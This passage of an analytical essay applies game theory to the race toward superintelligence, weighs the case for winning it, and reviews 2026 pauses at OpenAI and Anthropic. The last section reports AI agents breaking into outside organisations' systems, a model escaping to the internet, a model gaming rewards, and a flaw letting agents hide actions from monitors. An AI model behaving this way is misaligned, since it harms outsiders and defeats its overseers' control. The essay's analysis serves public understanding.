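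Quick detection gives each firm a reason to wait, because a firm that can see immediately when its rival stops loses little by letting the rival go first. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the paper on this point: "each firm would like to stop second". At moderate levels of trust, somewhat better monitoring can therefore break an agreement to stop at once, and only much better monitoring restores it.

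*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which firms choose their pace while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle. When the risk, the firms' profits and the speed of safety research are all low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies. At intermediate values, racing and going slowly are both equilibria, and when all three are high, only going slowly is. A lagging firm adds nothing to the danger, much as in the LessWrong post. Firms can still sustain restraint because they respond to each other over time, but this becomes harder if they can hide new capabilities until they release them, as a state could with a secret project.

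### When the players disagree

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and Roussel and colleagues assume that everyone knows *C*. Both papers list this among their limitations. If Washington puts the risk at 20 per cent and Beijing puts it at 5 per cent, the LessWrong example is a prisoner's dilemma by Beijing's estimate, so Beijing builds whatever Washington does. By Washington's estimate the game is a stag hunt, and it would prefer mutual restraint. But if only the winner's system matters, Washington does better by building too once Beijing builds, so both countries race.

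If each project can cause doom, Washington does better to hold back even if Beijing doesn't, and Beijing builds alone. The biological weapons treaty of 1972 had a similar outcome, but here Washington estimates a 20 per cent chance that Beijing's mistake will destroy the United States. Washington should therefore work harder at changing Beijing's estimate of the risk than at obtaining its promise to hold back, because if Beijing puts the risk at 5 per cent, holding back is against its own interest.

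Rivals are also likely to judge the balance of power differently because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles and measurements of what it can do are imprecise. In the LessWrong example, overconfidence about speed does not change the 9 per cent threshold. But at a 20 per cent risk, a state that expects to win nine races in ten must be about 55 per cent sure of its rival's restraint, up from 40. Overconfidence about control is worse because it lowers *q* and can put a state on the wrong side of the threshold.

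### Whose payoffs?

The thresholds are only as reliable as the values of *W* and *D*. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that for someone who cares about the very long future, the benefit of winning could equal or exceed the harm of doom. If the two are equal, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, and if the benefit is twice the harm, it rises to 67 per cent. Ash's figure would then be about right. The commenter doubted that officials reason this way, because few of them give the distant future so much weight, but thought they might have a more personal motive, since an early superintelligence could let a leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age.

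All four models, like the games in the first section, give each state a single payoff, but a leader's payoff may differ from the country's. Suppose winning is worth 1 to the country and 3 to its leader, who will hold the resulting power, and doom costs both of them 10. The leader's threshold is then 23 per cent, while the country's is still 9. At a risk of 20 per cent, the country is in a stag hunt but its leader is in a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues add that a party facing an election every four years may care about short-term results that conflict with the national interest. The Soviet decision to expand the biological weapons programme suggests that such differences can determine what a state does, since a scientist and a general involved in it had careers to advance.

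Roussel and colleagues nevertheless think governments are moving towards restraint, because restraint depends on how much harm leaders expect from losing control, and they believe leaders are coming to expect more. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed later that year, and the safety institutes that governments then set up. This is reasonable evidence that experts and officials take the danger more seriously than they used to. But the threshold for restraint depends on how the expected harm compares with the value of winning. The same warnings also describe how powerful the technology could be, so a leader who believes them may raise both estimates.

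## The case for winning the race, and the replies

A state has the most reason to race when it expects to control what it builds, values winning highly, doubts that its rival will hold back and dreads losing. Some influential Americans hold all four views about superintelligence. They favour controlled dominance, in which one state builds a superintelligence, keeps control of it and gains a decisive advantage over its rivals.

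### The argument as its holders make it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had spent a year at OpenAI researching how to control advanced AI, made the first full statement of the case in June 2024, in "The Free World Must Prevail", an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to mean billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. To show what a lead can do, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed Iraq's army, the world's fourth largest, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.

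Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and that a few months might be enough. He expects such a lead to be decisive even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

Aschenbrenner fears what the Chinese Communist Party would do with such power. A dictator whose soldiers and police were obedient robots would not have to fear a coup or rebellion, so his rule might never end. Aschenbrenner has little faith in a treaty, because a country that secretly broke it could pull decisively ahead within months. He wants the United States and its allies to lead by perhaps two years and to spend part of that lead on safety. Once it was clear that they would win, they would offer to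 leave China alone and share the peaceful benefits if it accepted rules against the spread of the technology.

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a similar idea in the first of its 32 recommendations. According to MeriTalk, it asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) describes a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China.

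Heads of AI companies have made the same case. In October 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority". He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of America's dominance after the Soviet collapse. Rendall and colleagues quote statements from August and September 2026, in which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta favoured "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" and Donald Trump proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Both statements are about leading in AI generally, and Katzke and Futerman point out that a country can pursue a general lead without racing to superintelligence.

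The full argument for racing depends on four premises: that engineers can achieve control in time, that being first gives a lasting advantage, that the rival is racing or soon will be, and that a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as losing control. Without the last premise, the gamble would be hard to justify.

### Can control arrive in time?

Few advocates of winning think control is easy. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, urges the "Free World" to win the race while admitting that any winner would still face existential risks. Aschenbrenner explains the difficulty in *Superalignment*, section IIIc of *Situational Awareness*. Companies steer their systems largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and training makes well-rated behaviour more likely. He expects this method to fail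 as systems get cleverer. If a system writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented, the rater cannot tell whether the code contains a security hole, and so cannot penalise one.

Aschenbrenner still calls the problem solvable. He proposes that researchers first align systems only somewhat cleverer than people, then have those systems work out how to align stronger ones. He is hopeful about the first stage because judging work is easier than producing it, one AI system can point a human rater to the suspicious line in another's code, and good behaviour learned on easy problems may carry over to hard ones. He and his colleagues at OpenAI tested the last idea by having a small model supervise a larger one. The larger model did better than its supervisor but fell short of its full ability.

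In 1915 gas blew back over the men who released it, and engineers mostly fixed the problem within about two years. If AI progress is gradual, loss of control might also be fixable. But the designers of gas projectors could fire one, see what happened and try again. Improving the projectors also did not make the wind harder to predict, whereas AI systems become harder for their makers to check as they become more capable.

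Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take this second view. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.) They compare controlling AI to steering a large institution, which can drift from its purpose and needs constant adjustment, with no final solution. They worry most about an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. Nobody could safely rehearse its later stages, and they think a full-speed recursion would probably end in loss of control even with the best existing safeguards.

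More money and time would surely help, but a race uses up the time. Aschenbrenner says that the leader may need to delay for six months at a critical point. The MIRI treaty proposal estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. By that estimate, one such delay would use up the entire American lead. A government that believes a few months will decide the race will also be reluctant to spend any of them on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would want to spend time on safety, because they see little sign that it cares whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned.

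Later evidence has somewhat weakened the case for Aschenbrenner's optimism. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks the essays' forecasts, Dubach attributes this to research on deceptive behaviour in AI systems. Loss of control looks more like a problem that grows with capability than one that can be fixed once, like a leaking gas pipe. Our ability to solve it may grow too, if AI systems can do honest research on their own alignment, but nobody knows which will grow faster.

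### How long a lead lasts

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it arrived as a sudden leap and could defeat nuclear deterrence. If military gains came gradually, as they did with industrialisation, rivals could build their own systems and keep up. Sceptics also point out that even brilliant inventions must be procured and manufactured before they reach an army.

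The Gulf War is a questionable guide here because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A disarming strike that destroyed 99 per cent of a country's 300 warheads would leave three, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States would risk losing even one major city to win a war with China. James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countries could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They compare people guessing at a superintelligence's abilities with gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

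The United States has held a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon before. It was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it gained great influence but no lasting dominance. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), a short version of Katzke and Futerman's argument, notes that after the monopoly ended, during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Supporters of racing can fairly reply that an atomic bomb does not design a better bomb, whereas a superintelligence could widen its owner's lead. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a first mover's advantage might persist for years or indefinitely.

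But spies might shorten any lead. The Manhattan Project leaked secrets despite wartime security. In 2024 Aschenbrenner himself thought American laboratories were so badly protected that China could steal their main methods, or even the weights of a finished system. He wanted the government to lock the laboratories down. Without that, his account gives little reason to expect a lasting lead.

### Sabotage before the finish

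If a lead would be decisive, a rival that believed this would have strong reason to act before the leader finished. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a project to build superintelligence threatens other states whether it succeeds or fails, because success would put them at the builder's mercy and failure might kill them. They expect rivals to disable such a project, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

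They describe a series of possible attacks, each more severe than the last. Spies would first learn what the project was doing. Insiders or hackers could then corrupt the training data or make chips fail slightly more often. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants would come next, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Burying the data centres would not help much, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage the work.

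*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects the Commission's Manhattan Project because satellites would easily spot a secret compound full of AI chips, and China would not wait quietly for American terms. It also doubts that a voluntary moratorium would work, because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would be supposed to trigger a halt. Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal once victory is certain has the same weakness as the Manhattan Project, because China has the most to gain from an attack when it sees that it is about to lose. He concedes that at first "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". China also claims Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

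The threat of sabotage could keep a state from building superintelligence even when the risk of losing control is small. In the earlier example with a 5 per cent risk, a state that builds alone expects to gain 0.45. If its rival has a 60 per cent chance of stopping the project, and the builder would then lose 0.5 in wasted money and damage, the expected result is −0.12. Without that loss, sabotage would shrink the expected gain but not make it negative. Sabotage also gives the rival a way to protect itself without building its own superintelligence.

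It is much less clear whether the standoff would be stable. Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows that an attack would bring retaliation. The victim might mistake many of the attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for ordinary software faults, since training runs often go wrong anyway. An attack mistaken for a fault delays a project but does not deter anyone from starting the next one. States would also have to agree on which projects were dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend clear warnings about escalation, inspections, and data centres far from cities.

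Governments have considered preventive attacks more often than they have carried them out. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction are unlikely to fight over it, and that cyberattacks may not stop a project. Open war over a data centre seems unlikely at present, but covert sabotage is easier to imagine. The risk of both would grow if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves.

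### Is China racing?

The Manhattan Project, which the Commission took as its model, began partly out of fear of a German bomb, though Germany gave its own bomb low priority. The evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is also thin. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the Commission described the two countries as "neck and neck" across critical technologies, with the leader varying by field, which is evidence of general technological competition rather than a race to superintelligence. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter, called the evidence behind the Commission's recommendation "threadbare".

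Aschenbrenner makes a better case for China's ability to race than for its intention to. By 2024 China could already produce chips comparable to the ones Nvidia had sold a few years earlier, and in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has. But he wrote about what would happen once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", so even he was forecasting a Chinese race rather than describing one under way, and he admitted that he did not know the party's intentions.

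Rendall and colleagues find no obvious public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They do not see either side using the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has let Nvidia sell some powerful chips to China, which would be odd in a race for survival. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from it. A reader commenting below the essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven cites recent Chinese planning documents and says that Beijing mostly wants to spread cheap models through industry and build AI into machines. A reader's comment is weak evidence, but others can check the documents it cites.

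Public silence does not prove restraint either, as Meselson's mistaken testimony about biological stockpiles showed. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. A large AI project would be harder to hide than a germ factory because it needs so much power and so many chips, but a government could let its commercial companies develop superintelligence openly without announcing a race.

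China's official statements on loss of control are fairly reassuring. China signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which lists unintended problems of control among the risks of the most advanced AI. In November 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But such statements are easy to make, and the Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty while expanding its own programme. Accepting inspections would be much better evidence of China's intentions.

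The premise is best read as a forecast that American policy can affect. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it concludes that the United States is doing so. If the United States builds superintelligence because it expects China to race, it could therefore cause that race.

### Ranking defeat next to extinction

People can favor racing without thinking they are likely to keep control of AI, because they may think that losing the race would be almost as bad as losing control. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials who felt the same way about AI might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

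The table extends Katzke and Futerman's example of a frightened United States that would build because it thought defeat was as bad as losing control. The table assumes that the state wants only to be safe and is sure to finish first if it builds, and that its rival has the same risk of losing control. Each figure is the highest risk of losing control at which the state would still build.

| How bad defeat is, compared with loss of control | Rival 20% likely to build | Rival 50% likely to build | Rival 80% likely to build |
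|---|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Half as bad | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| A tenth as bad | 2.4% | 9% | 29% |
| A hundredth as bad | 0.25% | 1% | 4% |

A government that thinks defeat is as bad as extinction, and that its rival has an even chance of building, will accept any risk of extinction from building up to 50 per cent. If it thinks defeat is a tenth as bad, it will accept no more than 9 per cent. So two governments could agree completely about the technology and about each other and still choose differently.

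The best reason to rate defeat as so bad is Aschenbrenner's fear that a tyranny with superintelligence would be permanent, so that later generations might not recover as they did from past defeats. But this is a guess about technology that nobody has built, and Aschenbrenner allows that the Chinese Communist Party might leave other countries alone. People living under a tyranny would also keep some chance of a better future, which extinction would rule out. It seems hard to justify treating defeat as equal to extinction, though rating it only a hundredth as bad would be too low for anyone who takes permanent tyranny seriously.

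Chinese leaders can rank an American victory the same way. If both governments accept a high risk to avoid defeat, each may kill the other's citizens as well as its own. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven observes that arguments against a pause usually rest on a hidden assumption that the harm from losing control would be smaller than the gain from supremacy. Hendrycks and colleagues would like governments to accept a risk of only about three in a million, the doubtful figure attributed to Arthur Compton.

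### Power at home

Winning could also endanger democracy in the winning country. AI Frontiers argues that a system able to defeat a foreign superpower would also be stronger than anything inside the United States. The few people in charge of it, in a government agency or a company, could ignore Congress, the courts and the armed forces. A single corrupt official, a coup or a hack would be enough to turn the country into an autocracy. A race would make this more likely, because people would build the system quickly and in secret, and the public might learn about it only afterwards.

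Aschenbrenner fears that obedient robot soldiers and police would protect China's rulers from rebellion, but they would protect an American ruler just as well. He sees the temptation and hopes that Americans will rely on the wisdom of the framers of the Constitution. He may be right that a democracy would resist longer than a one-party state. But the framers relied on institutions that could check each other, and a superintelligence under one institution's command would upset that balance.

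The risk of tyranny at home weakens the case for racing even if the winner can control its system. If an American victory had a one-in-four chance of bringing permanent tyranny, and Americans found that as bad as Chinese domination, the difference between winning and losing would shrink by a quarter. A government could reduce the danger by dividing command of the system among several branches, but that takes time and openness, which are scarce in a race.

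### The premises that 1969 lacked

No American official in 1969 expected biological weapons to bring world dominance. Even the Joint Chiefs, who valued them most, wanted them mainly as a deterrent. The Soviet Union then had almost no rivals in the field for two decades, but it gained no lasting lead.

Losing the race would also have meant something different in 1969. Officials feared a clandestine biological attack, but the United States had nuclear weapons to deter one. Advocates of racing believe a rival's superintelligence could overcome nuclear weapons, which would leave the United States with no substitute for a superintelligence of its own.

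Officials in 1969 suspected Soviet interest in biological weapons, and some thought the weapons controllable, but neither belief made much difference because the weapons had so little use. The same two beliefs would matter a great deal to a government that expected superintelligence to make it dominant. Nixon's decision gives such a government no reason to give up a weapon it thinks it can control.

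Moscow's decision of about 1971 is a closer comparison, because Soviet leaders expected genetic engineering to transform an unimpressive weapon, though it had not done so by 1990.

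## Pauses and races at AI companies in 2026

No government has yet had to choose between finishing a superintelligence and stopping short of one, so governments' actions don't reveal which game they think they are in. In 2026, the companies closest to building one made smaller choices of this kind. Their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, got into other organisations' computers without permission, and the companies had to decide what to stop, for how long, and whether to wait for their rivals to stop too.

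### Stopping alone

OpenAI had the most serious incident, the attack on Hugging Face in July. It immediately stopped its research clusters from running its most advanced models wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then gradually restored the work. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing to release. A model at that level can break into many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed Astra and told the White House. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called this possibly the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of hacking risks.

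On 18 August OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones tested the new safeguards. OpenAI admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring its models took about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. It restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, judged the safeguards good enough for release, and limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

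On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then suspended reinforcement learning and in-house use of its most capable models. The company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed on 1 October. During the pause, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set.

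Anthropic checked its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real computer systems from a test environment that an outside tester had wrongly left open to the internet. It halted outside testers' hacking evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also closed its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Meanwhile its engineers built a filter that detects a model trying to escape, blocks the action and alerts a person. By 31 August, when Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), both kinds of evaluation and most of the training were running again. Some high-risk environments stayed closed until people could review them.

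Anthropic had also interrupted work before any of these incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on a model that had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than a tenth of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work.

None of these halts depended on what another company did. Neither company asked to inspect its rival first or threatened to restart if the other kept going. On a small scale, they behaved like players in a harmony game. But the halts were short, each covered something the company could repair by itself, and each ended when that company decided the repair was good enough.

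### Slowing down together

The companies took a different line on the overall pace of development. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable, Anthropic used to promise to pause training if its models outran its ability to control them. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, the same month it gave up three days of work to repair one model. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

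The new policy fits the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which a large lead makes it worthwhile to pause alone. But the leading American companies are rarely far apart, so that condition will rarely be met.

In June the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research and policy arm, said the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the Institute's reason for not going first, which is that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a way to decide what to do next.

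The following month, employees of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, counts over 1,300 signatures. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists objections to the letter, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. The request makes sense in a stag hunt, because a company can lose by slowing down alone.

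Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told his staff in September that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). The next day Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, working inside it, the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
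3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI promised to match it. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He had not thought so in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them.

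The first step makes the other two easier, because companies could then learn whether their rivals had slowed down. It seems to work in part. The AI safety testers METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed the flaws affecting its main safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the testers had not verified this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

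### Is it really a stag hunt?

Taken at face value, these statements describe a stag hunt. But they are weak evidence, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma could make the same offer without giving anything up, much as the Soviet Union did when it signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

Amodei's position is also more complicated than the June offer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the benefits of AI and the danger of authoritarian states building it first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everybody. If he wouldn't, he prefers a slower race, like the careful baseline in the RAND model, to a world where nobody builds superintelligence.

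He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, and he attaches no condition about rivals. This promise resembles the one that Anthropic removed from its policy in February, except that the company's leaders would now judge for themselves when it applied.

American antitrust law is another reason companies ask the government to coordinate. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the deal without hearing any justification. Felstead explains that an agreed pause could look like such a deal. The features that would make it work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also prove to a court that an agreement existed. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding on grounds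 of public safety. A company that pauses by itself runs little legal risk, so even companies that trusted each other completely might halt their work separately and ask Congress to slow the whole field. A law that required developers to stop at certain danger levels would remove most of the problem, because companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other.

### What governments offered

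Washington rejected the request to slow AI development. The New York Times reported on 14 September that Donald Trump thought a smart president was all that was needed to rein in AI (cited by Rendall and colleagues). Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Beijing dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

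Beijing had some grounds for suspicion. Amodei's plan for cooperation with China kept American controls on chip exports in place, and Anthropic has separately argued for using those controls to keep America ahead. A proposal to slow down together is unlikely to build much trust while one side restricts the other's access to chips, though good inspections might make up for the lack of trust.

The two governments did agree on some smaller things. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called it simply an AI dialogue. Four days later, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated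 Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

Neither arrangement requires anyone to slow down. A warning about a rival's escaped agents is useful to a state whether or not it is racing, much as the United States and the Soviet Union could both gain from better locks on nuclear weapons. Audits leave each company's place in the race almost unchanged. Both agreements are therefore consistent with two governments that would rather race than stop but want to avoid accidents. IFP recommends using the dialogue to draft joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. If the governments did this, it would be much better evidence that they see the situation as a stag hunt.

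### A delay without an accident

Anthropic's announcements of 30 November fit the pattern less well. The company had delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and used the time to strengthen the model's security and improve its alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents". Anthropic promised to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

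Anthropic also did not wait for its competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan, points out that Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October. It also quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By that estimate, the six-week delay used up about a tenth to a quarter of the lead over China.

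The real loss was probably smaller. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic had also released two new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a report on the Bulgarian site Actualno. Anthropic has since paused general releases of further frontier models. The delay still concerned a particular system that Anthropic thought it was not ready to build safely, so it resembles the earlier repairs, except that no accident came first.

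A second measure is a clearer exception, because it limits overall pace and Anthropic adopted it alone. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. But Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days.

The gap between waiting 14 days and waiting 60 to 90 days matters if each generation of models helps to build the next. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer "lame" and supposes that six more generations might follow once AI systems start improving themselves in earnest. Six waits of 14 days add up to at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, about the extra time that Amodei said in September would greatly reduce the danger. By Amodei's own estimate,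 then, Anthropic's restraint on its own falls well short of what safety requires, though the longer waits it would accept under a law that bound everyone might be enough.

The games in the first section allow only two choices, to build or to refrain, but a developer can also choose how much to slow down. Anthropic's behaviour suggests that its first two weeks of slowing down are something like a harmony game, in which it gains from restraint whatever its rivals do. After that it seems to be in a stag hunt, where it would accept a good deal more restraint if its rivals were bound by the same rule.

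### Whose harm, and whose bill

The agents mostly harmed outsiders. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and Anthropic's models got into other people's systems. Amodei thought the economic damage from the Hugging Face attack was minimal. The companies would have had much less reason to stop if damage to their own machines had been their only concern. The harm to outsiders affected them through blame, lost trust and the threat of new laws.

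An example shows why this would produce both kinds of behaviour. Suppose an accident would do 100 units of damage, and a delay would reduce its probability from 30 to 10 per cent. The delay prevents an expected 20 units of damage, and the company saves whatever share of that it would have borne itself.

| | Company bears 10% of the damage | Company bears 30% of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| What the delay saves the company | 2 | 6 |
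| A two-week repair, costing 1 | stops alone | stops alone |
| A long slowdown while rivals race, costing 5 | keeps going | slows alone |
| The same slowdown if rivals join, costing 1.5 | joins | joins |
| Game for the long slowdown | stag hunt | harmony |

A company that bears a tenth of the damage repairs its systems alone and asks for coordination on any longer pause. OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly this. The right-hand column also shows a remedy other than coordination. If courts and customers made the company bear three times as much of the harm, it would slow down without waiting for anyone.

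Secrecy weakens the self-interested reason for restraint. The Soviet officials responsible for the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk blamed bad meat and faced few consequences. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents and publish what it found. Rules that force companies to report incidents therefore inform the public and also make companies take more of the harm from an accident into account, because they cannot hide it.

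The companies also had direct reasons to be careful. Thieves could steal a model's weights, and a model that cheats in training is a worse product. Anthropic moved its 150 engineers in April because it thought its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. This part of the harm falls on the company itself, and it probably explains the early repairs better than blame does.

### Other reasons to call for caution

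Critics suspect less admirable motives. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Amodei published his first essay while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. It announced the delay 11 days later, and its shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading that day. A reputation for caution may well appeal to investors, which could explain when and how publicly the company spoke, but it explains the closure of training environments in August less well.

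OpenAI had more to lose from a delay. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 per cent below its internal forecast. The main cause was a weak reception for GPT-6.2, the model it released after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI also hopes to list its shares. Delays do serious harm to a company in that position, so its halts in August and September are fairly good evidence that it thought going ahead would be worse. They are weaker evidence of what it will do next year, when it may feel that it can't risk another.

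Another suspicion is that the leading companies want rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to drug companies writing the approval process for generic medicines. That motive could explain why a company asks for mandatory testing, but not why Anthropic delayed its own model or why Amodei insists that obeying the new rules should not protect companies from lawsuits.

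Fear of regulators and courts is harder to separate from concern about accidents. An article posted by Rep. Lieu's office describes an AI Kill Switch Act that members of Congress proposed after the incidents. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Companies may have stopped partly to head off stricter laws. But this supports the self-interest reading, since the threat of a law is one way that harm to outsiders comes to hurt the company.

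### The five questions

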